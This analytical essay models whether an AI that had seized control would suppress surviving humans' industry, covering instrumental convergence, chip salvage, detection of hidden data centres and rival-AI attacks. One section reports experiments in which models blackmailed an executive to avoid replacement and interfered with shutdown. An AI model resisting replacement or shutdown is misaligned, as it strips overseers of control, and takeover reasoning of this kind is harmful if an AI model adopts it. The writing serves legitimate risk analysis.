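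The philosopher Gallow develops that last point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He then asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational AI if we knew nothing about its desires. He assumes that we expect every possible outcome to satisfy it equally well, that our uncertainty is symmetrical around that expectation, and that learning how much it likes one outcome gives us no information about how much it likes the others. Under these assumptions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two.

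When the AI has three or more acts to choose from, it leans towards those whose results are more certain. In one of Gallow's three-act examples, it has about a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act, compared with 33% and 29% for the other two. Gallow also finds that the AI is biased towards preserving its desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

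These biases don't all favour the same treatment of survivors. A free industrial society is hard to predict, so an AI that leaves less to chance might lean towards controlling it or killing everyone. But as Thorstad notes, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could leave an AI with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also proves that an AI with random desires, choosing among *n* acts, has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one. Such an AI would therefore have at least a 1 in 32 chance of choosing each of the six policies towards survivors, including neglect.

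*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans' ability to overrule an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goals are, so its incentive to limit that ability doesn't depend on assuming that its desires are random. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives us "an incentive, not a prediction". The size is crucial for suppression because the premise about cost depends on it.

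In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

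Most real choices aren't this simple, since each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. In his proof, an agent faces three possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving a 50% chance of each of the others, or raise the chance of one to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that likes two of the outcomes and hates the third should rule out the third, while an agent that cares about only one should raise the chance of that one to 60%.

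This difference could affect how an AI treats survivors. An AI that would be content with most futures gains most from preventing the few bad ones, which might include a future with a hostile rival. An AI that wants something very specific may prefer to put its effort into achieving it.

Tarsney's results are most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with it. A controlling AI already has such power and would presumably want to keep it. But Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, or who would have to give up a great deal to get more. An AI that owns everything except a few valleys has excellent prospects. If the people there have only a tiny chance of ever threatening it, stopping them adds very little to its power.

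He also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. His example is a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that each has absolute power over the pizza and could get any topping by asking for it. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. A rival AI with different goals would compete with the controlling AI, but a town with a hospital and a tram line might not. Even a strong tendency to seek power therefore gives the controlling AI much more reason to block rivals than to block industry.

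In a recent paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals. They reason that it requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. Even if they are right, the second premise is largely unaffected, because it is mainly about a rival that leaves the AI's goals alone but takes the resources the AI needs to achieve them. An AI that still has its goals has an ordinary reason to prevent that.

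### Experiments on replacement

All of this concerns ideal agents, but researchers have also tested whether existing models act against being replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

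Models also used blackmail in a version where the replacement would have had the same goals. The instrumental explanation doesn't account well for this, because an agent that cared only about its goals would have no reason to resist a successor that shared them. The models may have been imitating characters in stories about threatened machines. The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and left the model few good alternatives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour, so some readers may be wrong to conclude from these figures that the danger is greater outside the laboratory.

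Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a simpler test the same year. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow it, o3 interfered in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the model was simply trying to finish its work. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the interference stopped.

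Both experiments put the model under an immediate threat in the middle of a task. An AI that suppressed industry would be acting, perhaps for centuries, against a rival that nobody had designed yet. A model that tries to finish its mathematics problems may have no goals about what people build afterward.

### The motives that would lead to suppression

We can now write down what an AI would have to want. As before, measure everything as a share of the total value that the AI hopes to secure. Let *K*, *S* and *M* be its losses under killing, suppression and the best milder policy, each including both the resources used and the danger that remains. Let *a* be what it is worth to the AI that humans exist at all, and *b* the extra value it sees in their having industry. The AI chooses suppression over killing if

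*a* > *S* − *K*,

and over the milder policy if

*b* < *M* − *S*.

Suppose the losses are one, three and four billionths. The AI suppresses human industry if it values the existence of humans at more than two billionths and their industry at less than one billionth. If it instead values their industry at two billionths, it lets them build.

The AI therefore has to value people's existence while caring very little about how they live. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's numbers described an AI that comes close to this. It loses one unit of value for every human it kills, gains ten from a star it leaves to humans, and gains a thousand from a star it uses itself. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion units, which is far more than the solar system is worth to it but much less than the reachable universe is. It would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone, and then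 give people only what they needed to live and perhaps to be happy.

Even this AI couldn't suppress everyone's technology. Shutting down a working industrial society would kill many of the people who depend on it, which is the one thing the AI wants to avoid. It could keep a small group from rebuilding if the group had already lost its industry and learned to farm without it. But if it took over a world whose industry was still running, it would have to leave most of the factories open.

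## What survivors would have to rebuild to become a threat

The third premise of the argument is that survivors who kept a technology such as a foundry could eventually use it to make something dangerous. If they couldn't, an AI would gain nothing by closing the foundry, however strong its motives for suppression. The first half of the premise is an engineering claim that survivors might build or restore a rival AI, or make weapons that could hurt the AI in control. Whether a rival could then win anything is a separate question.

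Survivors could get an AI by salvaging one or by rebuilding the industry that makes AI. To salvage one, they would need working chips, a stored copy of a model's weights and enough electricity to run the model. A dozen people might manage that in a year. Rebuilding the industry, from mines to chip factories, would probably take a whole society generations.

Preventing survivors from rebuilding industry does little to stop them from salvaging old equipment. An AI could keep every village at an Iron Age level of technology and still miss a crate of computer chips in a cellar, next to a water mill that could generate electricity to run them.

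### Salvage

Survivors would find plenty of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed, on 8-bit arithmetic, of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 (*AI Chip Sales*). In January 2026, Epoch put the world's total at more than 15 million (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a higher Epoch figure of 20.2 million. The total is still rising quickly. Epoch estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 (*AI chips*).

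A few companies own much of this computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind may have had between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The largest AI data centre in Epoch's September 2026 ranking, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts. A controlling AI would presumably take such places first, since they are easy to find and useful to it, and survivors would have to look for what it missed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

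Survivors would need to salvage very few chips to run an AI model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor, the weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and running the model takes about 2 terabytes of memory on AI chips. Akash Network, another vendor, recommends a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Older or smaller models need less. According to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*, Kimi K2.6 needs eight H100 or H200 chips, Llama 3.3 70B needs one, and a small model such as Gemma 4 26B runs on a single gaming card.

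Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. Eight H100s would therefore draw about eight kilowatts, which a small water turbine could supply. Colossus 2 has a power capacity more than 100,000 times as large.

Survivors might not need AI chips. In *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face proposes running Kimi K3 on an older two-processor server with some help from a GPU. This might work because the model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts for each piece of text, so most of the weights can stay in ordinary memory. Fortune (2025) mentions that people could also link idle chips in homes, offices and games consoles. Survivors would have no internet to link them, but they could gather the consoles in one place.

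Kimi K3 would probably be no match for an AI that had taken over the world. It would be more useful for engineering advice, such as how to wind a generator or purify a chemical. Finding the weights of an unreleased frontier model would make survivors a more serious threat. A recent copy of the controlling AI would presumably side with it, but an early version, saved before training gave it the same goals, might not. Scher and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which can no longer rely on controlling training alone once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running.

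Any GPUs that survivors salvaged would eventually fail, but estimates of how soon vary. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, from Tom's Hardware, repeats a claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years, attributed to a specialist at Google's parent company whose identity it could not verify. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* gives up to five years for GPUs under lighter use and up to eight for well-kept gaming cards. Sean Goedecke collects evidence for longer lives. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Someone else reported that an academic cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years.

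If chips kept failing at 20% every six years, about 16% would still work after 50 years and 2% after a century. These estimates are probably too high for machines in constant use, because old electronics tend to fail faster, but chips switched off in a dry room should last longer than chips under load. A large stock would also help survivors, since a million missing chips would include a hundred working ones even if only one in 10,000 lasted.

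The model weights might be harder to preserve than the chips, since hard drives and flash memory can lose data over a few decades. Salvage is therefore most dangerous to the AI soon after the takeover. To prevent salvage, the AI would hunt for chips and drives, and could ignore the chip foundries.

### How little compute would be enough

Survivors who found chips but no useful weights would have to train a model, which takes far more computing than running one. Researchers measure training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a draft treaty. The notes to its *Article V* calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years at half their peak speed. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, according to the *Summary* (2026) of an agreement that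 Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, Soares's institute. Sixteen chips would need over twenty years to do that much computing, and a thousand would need about four months.

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². They would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored building, an amount MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Other proposals would allow much larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight, and the four that limit training set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous AI.

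They also expect any fixed limit to become less safe. Better methods have cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Ten more years at that pace would reduce it about 59,000 times, so a job that now takes 10,000 H100s would fit on a good home computer. But survivors couldn't count on the trend continuing, because it depends on a workforce that Scher and colleagues put at thousands or tens of thousands of people, many of whom can test ideas on large clusters. A few hundred people with 16 old chips would progress more slowly, although they would start with whatever their predecessors had written down.

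The dispute over how far the hardware requirement could fall is mostly about running an AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a researcher who studies brain-like AI estimates a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that someone already knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years making it efficient.

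The brain sends roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals across its synapses every second. If each signal does the work of about one arithmetic operation, a computer needs at most 10¹⁴ operations per second to match it, and a top gaming card can do nearly that many. The researcher expects that a program could need far fewer operations by using the brain's methods without imitating its cells, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. A commenter on the post accepted the number of signals but objected that they are very sparse operations and that the comparison ignores how GPUs run neural circuits.

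Others give higher figures or much wider ranges. Joe Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, put the median requirement for one kind of brain model at around 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gave a chance of under 10% that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹. The lower figure is about one H100 chip, and the higher is about a million. Forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 3 × 10¹⁷, or about 300 H100s. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit a human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, but he thinks that getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

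These are estimates of what is possible in principle, and survivors would still have to find a program that achieves it. Nobody has published one that makes a gaming PC as intelligent as John von Neumann. The low estimates would matter most if someone discovered such a program before the takeover, or if the controlling AI discovered one and let it leak.

A ban on computers would have to cover even the weakest machine that could run a dangerous AI. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* ranks several machines by danger. It rates the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as almost certainly safe, partly because a normal human vocabulary wouldn't fit in its memory. It rates the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer about as powerful as a late-1990s desktop, as probably safe. The writer is unsure about the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, but thinks thousands of them wired together would probably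 be dangerous, and that any of the world's ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run a dangerous AI. Those supercomputers are more than two trillion times as fast as the Commodore 64, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about where to draw the line.

In a footnote, the same writer expects an advanced AI to stop people from building powerful computers, because a hostile AI created on one would endanger it. This is close to the suppression argument but covers only computers. Even a very strict ban would spare most of industry. Manufacturers can make a Commodore 64 with chip features about 10 micrometres wide, and a desktop as fast as a Cray-1 with features of about 0.35 micrometres. An AI could ban chips with features finer than either of these sizes and still allow steel, railways, power stations and vaccines. The writer would add a safety margin of at least a thousand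 because people can connect small computers, but no such margin would require banning forges or trams.

### What a chip factory depends on

Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks in making advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. TSMC and ASML each employ tens of thousands of people, and ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Much of what these people know is not in any manual, as AI Impacts pointed out when it argued that an AI would need these workers.

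Survivors could try making older chips, which are far easier to produce but far slower. A desktop with 0.35-micrometre chips does about 160 million operations per second, while an H100 does nearly 10¹⁵ by the definition in *Article II* of the companion's draft treaty, so equalling one H100 would take about six million such desktops. Unless the lowest estimates of the compute needed are right, survivors would have to get most of the way back to present-day technology.

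Scher and colleagues think a country might need "a decade or more" to rebuild the infrastructure if governments dismantled all AI chips and the industry that makes them. That country would still have its universities, its power grid and other countries to trade with. A decade is therefore about the fastest that survivors could complete this last stage of rebuilding under selective control, if they kept a modern economy and lost only their chips. Survivors without a grid would take much longer.

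### A million people in a river valley

Suppose a million people live in a large river valley a generation after the takeover. They farm with animals and hand tools. They can read, and they have libraries and plenty of scrap metal in the ruins, but no electricity or working chips. The AI leaves them alone. Nobody has measured how long each step of their recovery would take, so all the ranges below are guesses.

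| Step | Years (guess) | Signs it gives off |
|---|---|---|
| Better farming, spare labour, workshops | 10–50 | New fields, charcoal smoke |
| Iron and steel, from scrap and then from mines | 10–50 | Furnace heat, smoke, spoil heaps, cart and barge traffic |
| Engines, a power grid, bulk chemicals | 20–100 | Dams, power lines, lights at night, chemical emissions |
| Precision tools, very pure materials, simple chips | 20–100 | Steady power use, unusual waste gases, little else outside |
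| Chips close to those of the 2020s | 30–200 | Very large factories with constant power and water use, long supply routes |
| A data centre and a trained AI | 5–50 | From 0.1 to hundreds of megawatts, waste heat |

If each step has to wait for the one before, the total is about 100 to 550 years. As a rough check, the world took 191 years to cover most of the later steps, from Michael Faraday's first electric generator in 1831 to Nvidia's release of the H100 in 2022. The world had no instructions to follow, but its population was more than 1,000 times the valley's at the start and about 8,000 times by the end.

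The valley's population may be its biggest problem. In a rough draft on recovery from the collapse of civilisation, Luisa Rodriguez estimates that one farm worker using the methods of Britain's agricultural revolution could support five other people. At that rate, the valley would need about 170,000 farm workers. If half of its people work, that leaves about 330,000 for everything else, including mines, schools, railways and hospitals. Matching the workforces of TSMC and ASML alone would take a large share of them. The valley would probably have to grow before it could make advanced chips. Growing to ten million people would take about 230 years at 1% a year, or 115 years at 2%, so the lower end of the range looks optimistic.

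Rodriguez considers a worse starting point, in which people have lost even farming. She guesses that they would need 100 to 3,700 years to regain present technology in the best case, and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case. She assumes that leftover books, machines and materials would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster than the first time. Industrialisation is the most uncertain part because, while farming began independently in several regions, only one industrial revolution has happened, so nobody can tell how likely it was. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020, and warns that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. She now thinks recovery is more likely to stall than she did then, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

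A salvaged AI could help the valley rebuild faster. Someone with a working copy of Kimi K3 could ask it why a furnace kept cracking. It could spare them many failed experiments, but it couldn't supply the missing workers or the ultraviolet light.

### What gives survivors away

Most of the signs in the table appear early in rebuilding, when they are hardest to hide but are the weakest evidence that survivors are building AI. A blast furnace is visible from orbit, for example, but it could be making iron for ploughs. A hidden computer is better evidence of a rival AI, but it is much harder to find.

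According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The notes to *Article V* similarly describe clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find, 10,000 as probably still fairly easy, and 1,000 as unclear, and add that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

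These limits describe what people can detect with public data and known methods, and some come from a single analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that deliberate concealment could make a search less effective, and that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A small data centre is hard to find today partly because its 100-kilowatt load doesn't stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. In a valley without a grid, the same load would be the only one for hundreds of kilometres. The more industry an AI allows, the more places survivors have to hide a computer, which is a reason to suppress industry. But suppression only helps the AI find computers above a certain size. Eight salvaged chips powered by a water wheel could escape notice even in a valley with no industry, especially under a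 thick roof.

Chip factories are an easier target. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today. A secret factory might become possible if a dangerous AI needed only simpler chips, but they expect it would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplied. If an AI in control collected the existing chips and controlled every factory that could make new ones, it would have to search for hidden computers only once, at the start. In the valley, it could let people complete the first three steps in the table, and perhaps the fourth, before it had to act.

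### Weapons

The third premise also covers weapons, and how much industry survivors would need depends on the weapon. Building nuclear weapons requires large specialised plants and a great deal of power, though survivors might find some that the AI had failed to collect. Long-range missiles and anything that can reach orbit require advanced metalworking and chemistry. Biological weapons need a laboratory and trained people, but no heavy industry. Scher and colleagues give them as a possible example of a technology that is relatively cheap to use and infeasibly difficult to defend against. Simple sabotage, with tools or ordinary explosives, needs only a workshop, and malicious software needs a computer and some connection to the machines it attacks.

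Biological weapons are the most worrying of these for people, but they can't directly harm a data centre. They threaten an AI only if it still depends on human workers, or if it spared people because it valued them. In the second case, it has a reason to watch certain laboratories to protect the survivors. Chemical weapons are similar, although a corrosive substance could damage equipment at close range.

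Nuclear weapons can destroy machines directly, and their electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics over a wide area. Missiles can reach the AI's sites from a distance. Sabotage and malicious software can damage machines without the industry needed to build these weapons, but saboteurs have to get close to their target, and a hacker has to outwit an AI that is probably far better at hacking. A small group could blow up a power line even in a world without steelworks, so suppressing industry wouldn't protect the AI from such attacks.

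If the AI has moved most of its machines into space, survivors can reach them physically only with rockets or very powerful beams. Either would take large factories and a lot of energy, and testing the rockets would require launches visible from hundreds of kilometres away.

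## Whether a rival AI built later could endanger the first

Suppose that survivors, after centuries of work or through a lucky find, switch on an AI that doesn't share the controlling AI's goals. The third premise holds only if this new AI is also dangerous to the first. The controlling AI has been growing all that time, and if it could defeat the new one without effort, it would have little reason to stop humans from rebuilding technology.

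### A dispute about compute

The most direct exchange on this point is in the comments under Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). The post describes how training a model with human feedback on many different tasks could end with the model seizing control. A reader asked why the model would bother, since God would have no reason to take over from the ants. One reply was that an AI with godlike abilities might well leave Earth alone, but would first have to get through a period when humans could still take back control, for instance by destroying its data centres.

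Another commenter objected that humans might build a second AI that broke out and threatened the first, so the first would want to neutralise their computers. The commenter thought killing everyone would take less than a day, while the alternatives that came to mind seemed complicated. One was a world government that stopped people from building computers, and another was a separate AI to oversee Earth, which the commenter assumed would be very difficult to build.

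The other side argued that the AI wouldn't have to stop people from building computers. If it had far more compute than anyone could gather on Earth, it could "easily defeat the kind of AIs we could train" and wouldn't need to watch people especially closely.

The worried commenter accepted that the disparity would be enormous but didn't know what followed from it. A hundred soldiers would barely be a nuisance to an army of a billion, but the commenter was less confident that a small AI would be equally harmless to one with a trillion times as much compute. Nine days later, they added that the small AI probably wouldn't threaten the large one's existence. They thought it only had to make the large AI lose notably more resources than killing all the humans would, and that this loss might be many orders of magnitude greater.

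The commenter is right that a rival doesn't have to win to be worth preventing. In the formula for the fourth premise, even a small loss *d* justifies prevention if prevention would set the AI back less. But the commenter, like Soares, compares the danger only with the effort of killing people, and that comparison doesn't help once the AI has decided to spare them. Neither tried to estimate how much damage a small AI could do.

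### How the lead grows, and where it stops

Suppose that the first AI doubles its resources every year and that survivors need 50 years before they can switch on a rival. By then, the first AI's resources and whatever lead it had at the takeover would have grown by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Survivors in a valley without electricity would probably need centuries.

Once the rival is running, it can grow too. If it also doubles every year, the ratio between the two never changes. To catch up, it has to grow faster. If it is *n* doublings behind and makes *h* doublings a year while the first AI makes *g*, it draws level after

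*n* / (*h* − *g*) years.

If the first AI doubles every year, a rival that is 50 doublings behind and doubles every six months would need 50 years to catch up. By then the rival would have doubled 100 times. Even if it had started with a single chip drawing one kilowatt, at the same efficiency it would need far more power than the Sun produces.

The same limit applies to the first AI. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10¹³ times present human energy use, so an AI that started with today's energy supply and doubled it every year would be using all of the Sun's output after a little over 44 years. To grow further, it would have to reach other stars, and it couldn't keep doubling every year, because nothing travels faster than light. In twice the time, it could reach at most about eight times as many stars.

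Survivors on Earth would have a much lower limit on their energy. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a figure Eliezer Yudkowsky uses to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't leave a gap in its solar collectors for humanity's sake. If it did leave one, and survivors captured all the light that came through, they would have about 9,000 times the energy people use now. The AI would have about two billion times as much as the survivors.

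Because of these ceilings, the first AI's advantage eventually stops growing with time, at least within the solar system. If it is already using all of the Sun's energy, a rival that appears after 5,000 years is no further behind in energy than one that appears after 50. The first AI might still know more, but that lead could also shrink if technology has a limit and both sides approach it. A patient society could therefore get closer than the 2⁵⁰ figure suggests, though it would still be behind by two billion to one.

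### When a larger AI could still be hurt

The comparison with armies fits a model of battle that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of soldiers still standing on each side. If every soldier can shoot at every enemy and both sides shoot equally well, *A*² − *B*² stays constant during the fight. A billion soldiers who wipe out a hundred would lose, on average, about five millionths of one soldier.

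In that model, attackers remove defenders one at a time. A small AI would be dangerous only if it could do damage out of all proportion to its size. Let *R* be the first AI's resources and *r* the rival's, let *f* be the share of *R* that the first AI spends on defence, and let *k* be the number of units of defence it takes to stop one unit of attack. The attack gets through if

*k* × *r* > *f* × *R*.

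A lead in resources protects the AI only to the extent that the AI spends them on defence. With *R* two billion times as large as *r*, an AI that spent everything on defence would be safe unless defence took two billion times as many resources as attack. An AI that spent a millionth of its resources on defence would be in danger if defence took only 2,000 times as many.

The AI also has to spread its defences over all its sites, while a rival can choose one to attack. With a million sites, each would have only about a five-hundredth of the rival's strength to defend it, so the rival could take one even if attack was no easier than defence. It would then hold a millionth of the sites and have to face the rest. Spreading out makes an AI easier to hurt but much harder to destroy, unless the rival has an attack that spreads from one site to another.

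An attack would most obviously spread through software. If the rival has a 1% chance of finding a fatal flaw in any one design, it has the same 1% chance against a million copies of that design, but only a one in a million chance of finding a flaw in all of three unrelated designs. Survivors who had salvaged an early version of the controlling AI could practise attacks on it, since some of its flaws might remain in later versions.

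The AI could respond by running several designs, keeping backups disconnected, and refusing any message from Earth. But minds built differently might come to want different things, so running several designs could create the rivals the AI feared. It might also write software without such flaws. Human programmers can already prove mathematically that certain small programs meet their specifications, and a much more capable AI could presumably do this for larger ones. Either way, suppressing industry would do little about the problem, because hacking doesn't require heavy industry.

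A few dangers might not depend on size. A commenter on Cotra's post mentions vacuum collapse. Some physical theories allow empty space to have a more stable state than its present one. If any region fell into that state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, no matter how many data centres the AI had. If survivors could trigger this, an AI would have an excellent reason to stop them. But cosmic rays collide at energies well above those human particle accelerators reach, and the universe has survived, so triggering a collapse would probably take an enormous and conspicuous machine. The AI could ban that machine and still allow ordinary technology such as tramlines.

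Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other destructive technologies that advanced AI might bring, including bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology, and technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. Bioweapons don't harm machines, and drones would have to get past the AI's own drones. Self-replicating machines are more worrying because a small group could release a few and let them multiply, but they would need matter and energy that the first AI already controls. The unanticipated technologies are the hardest to dismiss and give the best reason for a broad ban.

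Such a discovery becomes more likely the longer survivors have. In a reply collected in *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace doubts that even constant policing by drones could contain people for 10³⁶ years, the figure he recalls for how long life could last in the universe. He imagines someone like Ramanujan, the largely self-taught Indian mathematician, working out the basics of an AI in his head and finding a hidden place to run it. Pace also considers the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. If each century brought a one-in-a-million chance of such a discovery, survivors would be expected to make about 50 in that time.

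That calculation puts *p*, the chance of serious damage, close to 1 for an AI that keeps everything it values near the Sun. But it assumes that the chance per century doesn't fall. The first AI would also be making discoveries, and with two billion times the energy it would probably make most of them first.

### Soon after the takeover

These ratios all assume an AI that has had decades to build, but an AI could take over well before then. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they coordinated, because they could come to outnumber people and have more resources. An AI that took over this way would be no cleverer than the people it controlled, and one built later might be much cleverer.

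An AI in control might also be unable to maintain itself without humans. In Clara Collier's interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes what she calls self-sufficient AI, which has its own mines, factories, chip plants and robots and can keep growing without human labour. If a plague killed every human, such a system could still repair its machines, run its power plants and mine more materials. A controlling AI that couldn't do this would still depend on human workers, and a rival could hurt it by cutting off a few power stations or persuading the workers to stop working.

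At this stage, the first AI's lead in compute might be modest, and even a large lead might not protect it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't have to use much power. If a group of survivors found a much better design, they could do more with a hundred chips than the first AI could with a million. The first AI might also have stopped improving itself. In Nesov's scenario, early AIs pause because they can't yet build a superintelligence that shares their goals, which would leave them exposed to anyone reckless enough to go ahead.

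So a rival is most dangerous in the first years or decades, which is too soon for people who have lost their industry to rebuild it. A rival in that period would have to come from salvaged chips and weights, or from factories that were still running when the AI took over. The AI could search for the old hardware, but it couldn't close the factories while it needed what they made.

By the time a society in a river valley could make a chip, the first AI would normally have had generations to become self-sufficient and spread out. Suppressing early industry would matter only if something had kept the AI weak for all that time. The AI might have been seriously damaged in the takeover, or it might have built very little because it wants very little.

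### What a rival could still take

The AI also has less to lose to a rival once it expands beyond the solar system. While it has machines only on Earth, a rival that beats it could take everything it hopes to own. The same is true after the AI has built across the solar system, although the rival would have much more to defeat. Once the AI has sent probes to other stars at close to the speed of light, a rival on Earth can take only the Sun and its planets, and some nearby stars if the probes left them alone.

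The change is enormous for an AI that values the universe in proportion to its stars. Nesov cites an estimate of about four billion reachable galaxies. If each has around 100 billion stars, the solar system is one part in 4 × 10²⁰ of the total. Even if survivors were certain to build a rival that seized the solar system, *d* would be no larger than that fraction. The AI would still compare this loss with what it would give up to prevent a rival, which also shrinks relative to four billion galaxies. An AI that cared especially about its original home, or about something it kept there, would have more to lose.

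A rival could still reach the AI's probes by radio, because a radio signal travels faster than they do. If a probe leaves at 90% of the speed of light and a rival sends a message after it 50 years later, the message starts 45 light years behind and catches up after 450 years. At 99% of the speed of light, it takes almost 5,000 years. The message could contain a malicious program, which would endanger the probe if the probe were willing to run it. The probe could demand a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but a rival that captured the AI's headquarters might capture the key too. A probe would be safest if it ignored all messages from home, but it would then miss improvements and warnings from its own maker.

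### Whether the new AI would be an enemy

A new AI wouldn't necessarily fight the old one. Survivors would presumably try to build one that was loyal to them, but the suppression argument depends on alignment being hard. The people who built the first AI failed to align it even with the best laboratories in the world. Survivors working in secret, with old chips and little chance to test anything, would probably do worse, and the new AI might well care nothing for them either.

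The second AI would then have no reason to stay on the survivors' side if the first made a better offer, which it could easily do. A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. The second AI could accept that much, reveal where its makers were hiding, and have more than it could have gained by conquering the planet.

Such a deal would be hard to enforce. The new AI's only bargaining power is the harm it could do, and after it has surrendered, the first AI can stop honoring the deal. The first AI might also refuse on principle, because rewarding every newcomer would give people a reason to keep building them. The two might still make a deal work if each could inspect the other's code, or if the newcomer kept some means of retaliation. Otherwise, a weak rival might prefer to hide, or to leave the solar system in a direction where nobody would bother to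 follow.

An AI that shared the survivors' goals would be harder to bribe, but it would care what happened to them if it lost. If it thought its chance of winning was one in a billion, it would probably advise them not to fight, and it might negotiate better conditions for them. The dangerous rival is one that wants something the first AI will never grant and has a realistic way to take it.

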